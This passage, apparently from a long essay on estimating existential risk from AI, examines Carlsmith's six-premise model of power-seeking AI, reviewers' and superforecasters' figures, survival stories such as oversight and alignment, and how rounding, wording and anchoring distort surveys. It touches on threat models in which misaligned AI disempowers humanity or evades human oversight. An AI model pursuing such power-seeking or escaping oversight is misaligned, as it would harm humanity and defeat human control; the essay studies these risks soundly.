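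Carlsmith ran a similar test with the lowest and highest inputs he found plausible and got results from about 1% to about 40%. This range is much wider than the factor of three either way that Ord attached to his direct estimate. Carlsmith also reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. In Aird's database, Paul Christiano similarly says of his own estimates, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

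In a product, the effect of an error depends on its size relative to the input. Ten points is a quarter of 40% but only about a tenth of 95%. Changing the third premise from 40% to 50% therefore raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.4%, while changing the last from 95% to 100% raises it only to 5.4%. Someone who starts from his numbers would gain little by refining the last premise.

Suppose an estimate multiplies six inputs, each of which could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.25. If all the errors go the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 1.25⁶, or about 3.8. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps. The product is then typically wrong by a factor of 1.25^√6, or about 1.7.

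The errors in the steps of an AI risk estimate are probably related. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to control advanced AI will probably give figures that are too low for the third, fourth and fifth premises. Their errors will cancel out less than those of someone who multiplies six independent measurements.

### Where Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers gave their own figures. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The highest is nearly four million times the lowest, or between six and seven orders of magnitude greater.

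Four of the reviewers were academic philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and David Thorstad. The last row of the table leaves out the first premise, so it shows roughly how likely each person thought a catastrophe would be if APS systems became feasible by 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Levinstein | Tarsney | Wallace | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 75% | 55% | 10% | 75% |
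| 2. Incentives | 80% | 65% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 65% | 50% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 80% | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 80% | No figure | 98% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 12% | 3.5% | 2% | 0.00002% |
| Product of premises 2 to 6 | 8% | 15% | 6% | 17% | 0.00003% |

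The estimates from Levinstein, Tarsney and Wallace are within a factor of six of one another. Wallace's 2% is the lowest of the three only because he doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070. Assuming they were built, he put the risk slightly higher than Levinstein did and about twice as high as Carlsmith did. If Wallace had used Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise, his total would have been 11%. Wallace and Carlsmith therefore disagree mainly about technological progress, on which new evidence arrives every year.

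Wallace was somewhat less worried than Carlsmith about the third premise. He suspected that people would need to understand an AI's goals to build an APS system, so they would gain the knowledge needed for safety along with the capability. Tarsney was more optimistic than Carlsmith that people could avoid trillion-dollar failures. He also gave a 20% chance that permanent disempowerment wouldn't be an existential catastrophe, because the AI systems might be ones that humans should have empowered anyway. Levinstein wanted more attention to whether well-behaved AI systems could restrain the others, and to the possibility that people hand over power voluntarily.

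Thorstad's total is at least 100,000 times lower than any of the other three, even though he was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible. Most of the difference comes from two premises. His 0.1% for alignment difficulty is 400 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, and his 0.5% for disempowerment is 80 times lower.

Thorstad has since explained part of his scepticism in more detail. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for AI power-seeking needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, which Ord also relied on. He concludes that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes a strong enough version.

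If he is right, readers lose a major reason for a high estimate. But showing that nobody has established a claim doesn't show that it is almost certainly false, which a probability as low as 0.1% would require.

Raising a very low input by a few percentage points can also multiply the final estimate many times over. If Thorstad raised both of his smallest figures to 5%, he would still be expressing serious doubt, but his total would become 0.011%, or 500 times higher. Allowing for mistakes in the whole analysis would raise it even more. With a 1% chance that his reasoning is badly wrong and a 5% risk in that case, the overall probability would be at least 0.05%, more than 2,000 times what he stated.

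Among the other reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65%, Eli Lifland 30%, Neel Nanda 9%, Leopold Aschenbrenner 0.5% and Ben Garfinkel 0.4%. An anonymous academic computer scientist gave less than 0.001% but may have misunderstood the last premise. Excluding that reviewer and Thorstad, the estimates still ranged from 0.4% to a little over 77%, more than two orders of magnitude.

### Superforecasters on the same premises

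Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the six premises to a group of superforecasters. They first made forecasts alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and last updated their answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their median answers with Carlsmith's own from 2021.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
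|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that dangerous systems would be feasible and tempting to deploy. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. But they expected people to contain the damage nearly every time, and their probabilities for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The overall estimates of 1% and 5% don't show where they disagreed.

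Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' view. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on distant events. He also thinks the sixth premise is largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill gives no special authority. But the sixth premise accounts for only a small part of the disagreement. If the superforecasters had given it 95%, as he did, the product of their medians would still have been 0.5%.

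That product is 0.2% with their own figures, but their stated overall probability was 1%. They may have judged the overall risk directly instead of multiplying. But a gap can appear even if everyone multiplies correctly, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three people assess two premises. The first answers 100% and 10%, the second 10% and 100%, and the third 10% for both. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the three people's individual products are 10%, 10% and 1%, with a median of 10%.

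### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could avoid destruction by AI. They identify four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
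- **Oversight:** some of these systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They argue that each story has a weakness. Heavy investment in AI makes a permanent technical plateau doubtful, and millions of AI systems with only human-level abilities might be dangerous anyway. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but every country would be tempted to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Alignment may fail because humans and AI systems compete for resources. Oversight depends on people and devices that can fail. For example, an operator might miss a problem, or a switch might not work.

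Humanity survives if any one of the four succeeds, so doom requires all four to fail:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

The paper works through the opinions of several imaginary people. The middle columns of this table show the chance each person gives each story of succeeding, assuming the earlier stories have failed.

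| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist gives each story a nine times higher chance of failing than the strong optimist does. Over four stories, this becomes a difference of 9⁴, or 6,561 times, in the probability of doom. Someone who thinks each story has between a 5% and a 25% chance of success should put doom between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives 24% as the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is about 32%.)

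Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable and that the probability of doom is at least 5%. They point out that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight together need at least a 75% chance to keep doom at 5% or below (20% × 25% = 5%), which they call a strong attitude. But 80% isn't an extreme degree of confidence, and a person who gives each pair an 80% chance of saving humanity arrives at a 4% probability of doom. The argument is therefore much stronger against an estimate of 0.01% than against one of 2% or 3%.

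The 5% is also not comparable with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as doom, and include destruction by terrorists who misuse AI. Most importantly, their estimate covers a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's ends in 2070.

The long period matters most for oversight. As Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue, even small risks build up if they keep recurring. With a steady risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of destruction is about 10% over a century but 95% over 3,000 years. Keeping that chance below 5% over 3,000 years would require an annual risk below about one in 58,000.

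Assuming a steady risk is pessimistic, because people might use AI to keep improving oversight. The paper responds that safety won't always improve as fast as capability, so dangerous periods will recur, and that developers will be tempted to build more powerful systems whenever existing ones seem safe. These points are plausible over thousands of years, but we can infer much less from them about the next fifty.

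### Why one method gives low answers and the other high ones

Carlsmith's method has readers assign probabilities to a series of claims that must all be true for AI to cause a catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* has them assign probabilities to ways humanity could survive. Many people hesitate to give a high probability to any specific claim about an unfamiliar future, which lowers the estimated risk under Carlsmith's method and raises it under the other.

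Suppose someone gives a 30% probability to each of Carlsmith's six premises and to each of the four survival stories. Catastrophe requires all six premises to hold, so its probability is 0.3⁶, or 0.07%. Doom requires all four survival stories to fail, and each has a 70% chance of failing, so its probability is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The second figure is about 330 times the first, though the person knows the same amount about AI in both cases.

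An incomplete list also biases the two kinds of estimate in opposite directions. Carlsmith's estimate is too low if catastrophe can happen without all six premises being true. An estimate from survival stories is too high if humanity could survive in a way the list leaves out. Adding a fifth story with a 30% chance of success would reduce the 24% in the last example to 17%. Cappelen and colleagues see it as an advantage that their approach makes optimists explain how humanity will survive. This does expose unexamined optimism, but a failure to give such an explanation is only weak evidence that humanity won't survive.

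The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the tendency of long chains to give low answers the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways it could affect his report.

One problem is that people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control, and that each of three bad steps has a 90% chance of happening if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Before anything has happened, each step has a 50% chance. Someone who uses 50% for all three and multiplies gets 12.5%, but the correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%. Each step that happens makes it more likely that AI is hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance once the first has happened, and the third has an 89% chance once both have.

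Another problem is that people may avoid very high probabilities. If a person never gives any step more than 90%, a chain of six steps can't exceed about 53%, and a chain of twenty can't exceed about 12%, however likely the conclusion is. An author could therefore lower the estimate by dividing the same story into more steps. The third problem is that the list is incomplete. Carlsmith accepts this, so he treats his estimate as a lower bound.

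Carlsmith replies that asking for a single number, or using very few steps, can have the opposite fault of hiding how many things have to happen before a catastrophe. Some events do require many conditions, and a weakness in one method doesn't show that another is better. He also tried a version with only three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. This is some reassurance, but he admits it isn't much of a test, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

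Other people's answers give some evidence of the bias. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall and mentioned the fallacy as one of his concerns. The superforecasters' overall figure was five times the product of their medians, although multiplying medians may explain part of the gap. Most of the other reviewers gave overall figures that match their products, which could mean that they saw no bias or simply did the multiplication.

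Nate Soares, another reviewer, thought that survival, not catastrophe, required many things to go right. If survival needed six successes with an 80% chance each, humanity's chance of surviving would be 26% and the risk would be 74%. His own estimate of the risk used only three large steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Lifland similarly wanted more attention to what humanity would have to achieve to end the danger.

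Forecasters can estimate the risk by listing the steps that lead to catastrophe or the steps that lead to a good outcome. Neither approach is correct in general, because a good outcome can require several successes and each success can come about in several ways. Estimating the risk both ways is a useful check. If someone gets 0.07% from one list and 24% from the other, her answers depend mostly on how the steps are worded, and she should trust neither figure.

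### Adding up Ord's risks

Errors behave differently when probabilities are added. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives separate probabilities for about a dozen kinds of existential catastrophe over the next century, and Aird's database lists most of them. Ord gives one in ten for AI, one in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-caused risks, and one in 50 for other human-caused risks. He gives one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and one in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and supervolcanoes. His probabilities for the rest are negligible.

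If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is the product of the chances of avoiding each:

0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.82

This leaves a total risk of about 18%, close to Ord's stated total of one in six, or 17%. The small difference could be due to rounding. It could also mean that he thinks the risks tend to go together, for instance because a world that mismanages AI would probably mismanage engineered pandemics too. That would make the total lower than if the risks were independent.

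The agreement shows that Ord's figures are consistent with one another, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate. It is also a weak test of consistency, because the total must fall between the largest risk, 10%, and the sum of the risks, 19%, however the risks are related. A total of one in nine would also have passed. Ord presumably had the separate figures in mind when he chose the total, so it isn't an independent estimate.

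If every figure in the table were three times too high, the true total would be about 6%. If every figure were three times too low, it would be about 47%. In both cases the total is wrong by slightly less than a factor of three, about the same as its parts. A product of several numbers that were all three times too high would be wrong by far more. When the errors in a sum are unrelated, some cancel, and the total can be more reliable than its parts.

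This helps less when one term is much larger than the others. If the AI figure alone is wrong by a factor of three, Ord's total falls to 12% or rises to 36%. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together contribute about 0.3 percentage points before accounting for overlap, so better estimates of them would hardly change the total unless those risks turned out to be many times higher.

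### Arithmetic with powers of ten alone

If people can estimate a probability only to the nearest power of ten, it might seem more honest to calculate only with powers of ten. Ranking theory is a formal system for doing this. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed it in the 1980s to describe how firmly people disbelieve things and how they should change their minds, and the computer scientists Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl later connected it with rough probabilities.

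Every claim has a rank, which is a whole number. Claims that wouldn't be surprising have rank 0, and higher ranks mean greater surprise. On the rough interpretation, a claim of rank *n* has a probability of about 10⁻ⁿ, so rank 1 is about 10%, rank 2 about 1% and rank 3 about 0.1%. The two main rules are:

rank(A and B) = rank(A) + rank(B given A)

rank(A or B) = the lower of rank(A) and rank(B)

The first rule works because multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. Fodor gave his four stages probabilities of 50%, 10%, 10% and 10%, which have ranks of 0, 1, 1 and 1. These add up to rank 3, or about 0.1%, the nearest power of ten to his combined estimate of 0.05%.

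The second rule works when one possibility is far more likely than the others. If two mutually exclusive events have probabilities of 1% and 0.01%, the chance that either happens is 1.01%, and for most purposes the less likely event makes no difference. The rule also gives a reasonable answer for Ord's table. The lowest rank there is 1, so the total has rank 1, which corresponds to 10%, the nearest power of ten to 18%.

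The second rule fails when many possibilities are about equally likely. Suppose there are ten independent routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 1% probability. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Every route has rank 2, so the rule gives rank 2 for the total, or about 1%. Four such routes are enough to cause an error, because their total of almost 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% on a logarithmic scale.

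Published estimates often cover different numbers of routes to existential catastrophe, which matters when comparing them. Aird notes that Fodor's figure covers only one route and leaves out the misuse of AI and competition between powerful systems. Adding several such routes could change the total's order of magnitude, even if none were more likely than the one Fodor considered.

The first rule can fail too. All six of Carlsmith's premises have probabilities of 40% or more, so each rounds to rank 0. The ranks add up to 0, which would mean an existential catastrophe wouldn't be surprising, but his probabilities multiply to 5%. Even two steps at 50% each cause this problem, because they multiply to 25%, which rounds to 10%.

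Goldszmidt and Pearl avoid these errors by using powers of an infinitesimal instead of powers of one tenth. An infinitesimal is smaller than any ordinary positive fraction, so even ten million possibilities of rank 2 are together negligible beside one of rank 1, and multiplying any fixed number of ordinary probabilities can't produce an infinitesimal one. This makes the rules exact, but they no longer describe probabilities like 1% and 10%, which are only a factor of ten apart.

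People with order-of-magnitude credences can avoid the problem by calculating with ordinary numbers and rounding only at the end. Ten routes at "about 1%" then add up to about 10%, and six premises like Carlsmith's multiply to about 5%. This doesn't make the inputs more certain, but it keeps rounding from adding a second error that can be as large as the error in the inputs.

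## How far do the wording and format of a question shape the answer?

Rounding affects estimates before anyone uses them in a calculation. Grace and colleagues estimate that a typical researcher spent 16 minutes on their 2023 survey, which asked for many numbers besides the probability of human extinction. Each answer may therefore partly reflect how people fill in surveys rather than what they believe about AI. Changes in wording have shifted the typical answer among AI researchers by up to about a factor of two, while one change of format shifted the typical answer among the public by a factor of several hundred thousand.

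### Answers pile up on round numbers

Between 2016 and 2024, AI Impacts reported at least nine medians for its questions about extinction and "extremely bad" outcomes. Six were 5% and three were 10%. If respondents had given finer-grained answers, some of these medians would probably have been 6%, 7% or 8%. Survey researchers call this clustering of answers on round numbers "heaping".

The published shares imply that between 8% and about 20% of respondents in 2023 gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of exactly 5%. The median was 5% and 42% of respondents answered less than that, so at least 8%, or more than 200 people, must have answered exactly 5%. The upper limit is about 20% because 58% answered 5% or more and 38% answered 10% or more. Answers also clustered at 0%, which about one in twenty respondents gave to the general extinction question.

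Some of the answers at the ends of the scale may be mistakes. In another part of the survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with only half as much funding, computing or research effort. They received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about AI milestones gave probabilities that fell over time, even though an event can't be less likely to have happened by 2050 than by 2040.

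Heaping can make the median jump suddenly. When few people answer between 5% and 10%, the median stays at 5% until about half of the respondents answer 10% or more, then jumps to 10%. The share of respondents above a cut-off changes more smoothly, but heaping makes it important whether that share includes answers exactly at the cut-off. In one sentence, Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10% chance" of extinction or disempowerment, but their chart counts everyone who answered 10% or higher. With many answers at exactly 10%, the share above 10% could be much smaller.

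### What a round answer may stand for

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in the 1990s that many people who answer "50%" in a survey mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea, rather than that the event is as likely as not.

Answers of 50% that mean "I don't know" would distort the mean of the AI Impacts answers much more than the median. If 10% of respondents to the general extinction question wrote 50% for this reason, they contributed 5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%, which would be about 12.4% without them. The median of 5% would hardly move. Removing a tenth of the sample from the top half puts the new median at the old 45th percentile, which was also 5% according to AI Impacts when it combined the three versions of the question.

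The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari developed a way to work out how coarsely each person rounds from all of their answers to a group of probability questions. Someone who only answers 0%, 50% or 100% is probably rounding heavily, while someone who answers 3% to one question probably isn't. Manski and Molinari then replace each answer with the range of probabilities that would round to it. The table shows a simplified version.

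| Answers the person gives across the survey | "0%" could mean | "10%" could mean | "50%" could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0%, 50% and 100% | 0–25% | Never used | 25–75% |
| Multiples of 10% | 0–5% | 5–15% | 45–55% |
| Multiples of 5% | 0–2.5% | 7.5–12.5% | 47.5–52.5% |
| Any whole percentage | 0–0.5% | 9.5–10.5% | 49.5–50.5% |

If a person rounds to the nearest 10%, an answer of 10% still indicates the order of magnitude of their credence, since 5% and 15% differ only by a factor of three. But an answer of 0% could mean a credence of 4% or of one in a billion. Despite the rounding, we can therefore learn a good deal from the middle of the AI Impacts results, but very little from the bottom, where the most sceptical researchers are.

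The method assumes that people round to the nearest value they use, which is wrong for someone who writes 50% to mean "I don't know". It also assumes that they have a definite probability to round, but when Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari asked older Americans about dementia, nearly half had only an imprecise probability in mind.

### When a narrower event gets a higher probability

In 2023, AI Impacts used three versions of its extinction question, which differed by only a few words. The general version was about "future AI advances" leading to extinction or similar disempowerment. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

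Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so a catastrophe from AI advances in general must be at least as likely as one from loss of control. But the median estimate was 5% for the general question and 10% for the question about control.

One possible explanation is that an event seems more likely when people are given a cause for it. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made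 it easier to imagine. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may likewise give respondents a cause they might not have thought of themselves.

Another explanation is chance, magnified by people's tendency to answer in round numbers. The share of people who answered 10% or more was 47% for the general version and 51% for the version about control. Because these shares fall on either side of 50%, the median is 5% for the general version and 10% for the other. With samples of 1,321 and 661, two groups with identical opinions would differ by at least these four percentage points nearly one time in ten. Chance is less convincing as a full explanation because the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, though the groups that year had only about 150 people each.

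Adding a deadline had a clearer effect. The share who answered 10% or more was 41% among those asked about the next hundred years, six points lower than for the general version. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ninety. The difference doesn't show in the medians, which are both 5%.

AI Impacts argues that people who give 5% to a narrower version of the event must give at least 5% to the broader one. By the same logic, the 10% median for the version about control implies that the general median should be at least 10%. If someone pointed this out, respondents might raise their general estimate or lower the other one. The survey can't show which they would do, so whether 5% or 10% counts as "the" view of AI researchers in 2023 depends partly on wording.

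### Five boxes that add up to 100%

The same survey contains a larger inconsistency. When respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question.

The answer to the general question should be lower than the answer about extremely bad outcomes, but it is higher. Extremely bad outcomes include extinction and permanent disempowerment, and the question about them assumes that machines can already outperform people at every task. The general question makes no such assumption, so a higher answer would make sense only if people thought AI was *more* likely to destroy humanity if it never became that capable, and few would say so.

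The format probably explains some of the gap. Respondents who have to divide 100% among five outcomes must think about the good ones and leave room for them, while those given a single blank box think only about extinction. The five boxes could also push answers up, because a person with no opinion might give each outcome 20%, but a median of 5% suggests that most respondents didn't do this.

Questions about when advanced AI will arrive are even more sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. It asked others how likely machines were to be able to do so within a given number of years. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the combined date for both groups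 moved from 2047 to 2116. This disagreement affects any estimate of existential risk that, like Ord's, is based on the probability that such AI arrives this century.

### Should a survey ask about extinction at all?

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He thought many of its questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some asked people to assume that somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it. He complained that the survey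 encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, which distracted people from more urgent harms.

Dietterich's objection to the assumption applies to the question with five outcomes, but the three extinction questions don't include that assumption, and their answers were higher. Van Erven is right that the general version names no mechanism, but naming one wouldn't necessarily lower the estimates, since the version about loss of control had the higher median. His objection is stronger as a complaint about what the answers mean, because two people who answer 5% may be imagining completely different events. AI Impacts acknowledges that it's unclear what outcomes respondents have in mind.

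Grace replied that it is important to find out whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She also pointed out that she had written a detailed account of the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, which should catch some misunderstandings but can't prevent a question from drawing attention to its subject.

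Researchers can avoid suggesting extinction to respondents by asking an open question. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London did this in the survey where only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. AI Impacts instead gave its respondents a list of scenarios in 2023, and more than 30% said that a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

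These results measure different things. When people are asked an open question about their main concern, they name what comes to mind first and leave out their other concerns. A list reminds them of dangers they might have forgotten and lets them express concern about each one. Neither question asks for a probability, so the 3% is not evidence that researchers consider extinction unlikely, but it does suggest that few of them would bring up the subject unprompted. AI Impacts also notes that the University College London team had a response rate of only 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey.

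### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The largest known effect of format comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. When the organisers asked college graduates for percentages, the median estimate of existential risk was 5%. They also showed members of the public the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking for answers in the form "1 in X". The median in that format was about 1 in 15 million.

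The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues likewise describe the gap for existential risk from AI as nearly six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters and AI specialists in the tournament differed by less than one order of magnitude. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the organisation behind the tournament, speaking personally, said the size of the effect surprised the team.

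The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered more.

| | No examples of rare events | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | Median 5% | Not tested |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not tested | Median about 1 in 15 million |

A participant in the discussion proposed a way to separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Another would answer as "1 in X" after seeing common ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the first group gave tiny answers and the second didn't, the examples would be the cause. Another commenter expected the examples to have the larger effect.

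Asking for a percentage could easily push answers up. People tend to think in whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 100, so someone who considers extinction very unlikely but possible may write 1%, 2% or 5% without meaning anything so large. Asking for odds of "1 in X", with lightning as a comparison, could easily push answers down. People associate lightning with "this will almost certainly never happen to me", so those who think extinction is even less likely will choose a larger X, and they only have to type three more zeros to make their estimate a thousand times smaller.

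Examples of rare events can help people express a small probability they already hold, but they are harmful if people take the probability from the examples. Researchers could test this by asking about events with known frequencies, such as deaths from various accidents, in formats with and without such examples. The format that produces more accurate answers might still not be the best one for an event that has never happened.

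The typical member of the public therefore seems to have no order of magnitude in mind for the risk. If people firmly believed the chance was around 5%, a brief mention of lightning would not lower a similar group's estimate to 1 in 15 million.

It is less clear whether the wording and format of a question also shape experts' answers. One commenter asked whether AI experts, who are often said to put the chance of extinction at a few percent, might have said "1 in 50,000" if asked differently. Nobody has reported running this experiment on AI researchers.

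AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who say 5% mean something tiny. A person who believes 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if people used 5% to mean "almost nothing" but meant 10% more or less literally. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines have probably come across more examples of unlikely events, yet their estimates are somewhat higher than other people's, not lower.

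The point about 0% and 1% is persuasive for people who start with a tiny number. It is weaker for people who start with only the thought "unlikely, but worth taking seriously" and then look for a matching figure, because 5% is an obvious choice. The last argument also has a gap, since people who worry about AI are more likely to think about it at length. AI researchers are probably much less sensitive to format than the public, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change their median by a factor of 750.

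### Seven boxes at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The audience answered a survey before and after the event, which also included a discussion and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 50% beforehand and 70% afterwards among the 89 people who completed both surveys. The survey used AI Impacts' general question with two changes. It asked people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", and it replaced the blank box with seven ranges, divided at 5%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%. Each range was also described in words, from "very unlikely or impossible" to "near certain".

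The 50% and 70% figures are midpoints of the options that contained the median person, not numbers anyone in the audience gave. The median rose by 20 points because it crossed from one option to the next, while the mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 chose the same option twice.

The options are also poorly suited to small probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 4% and someone who puts it at one in a million would tick the same box, and Kestin and Soares count both as 2.5%. The AI researchers' median of 5% lies on the boundary between the two lowest options. The middle option, "roughly a coin flip", is an easy choice for people who don't know, and before the event only 17% of the audience felt "very" or "completely" confident in their answer. People may also assume that the middle of a scale is a typical view.

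Before the talk, the audience's median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, but the answer options can't explain the whole gap. The attendees had chosen a talk with an alarming title, and about half of the roughly 180 are missing from the matched results. Kestin and Soares also mention the assumption of unimpeded development, advances in AI since 2023, and possible pressure to agree with the speaker. With so many differences, the comparison can't reliably show the effect of any one of them.

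The changes during the evening are more informative because the wording stayed the same. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. An hour of discussion can evidently shift the estimates of people who have had little time to form them.

### The pull of a number that people have already heard

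People's estimates tend to move towards whatever number they have just seen, an effect known as anchoring. In an experiment from the 1970s, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries were members of the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who had seen the 10 and 45% among those who had seen the 65. A published estimate of AI risk may influence answers even more, because it seems relevant to the question and the number on the wheel obviously wasn't.

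On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed that AI could kill all humans. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance at ">10% within the next decade". This is a lower limit, so his estimate could be 11% or 60%, but the L.A. Times asked in its headline whether there was "really a 10% chance".

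The next day, a presenter on the BBC's *Newsnight* asked the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton whether he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he replied that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate".

The presenter supplied the figure and Hinton accepted it. We can't tell from his answer what he would have said to an open question, or whether he would have found 5% or 20% just as reasonable. He didn't take the number from the BBC, though. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he first gave about 10% in 2023 and raised it a year later. But these two statements, made within about a day of each other, shouldn't count as two independent estimates of 10%.

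Hinton has also expressed different degrees of certainty about the risk. In the same interview, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he called it "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1%. On CNN, IBTimes Australia reports, he said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". If nobody can estimate the probability, it is hard to see how he can rule out 1%. He may instead have been advising caution, since it can be foolish to rely on a low estimate even if you don't know that it is wrong.

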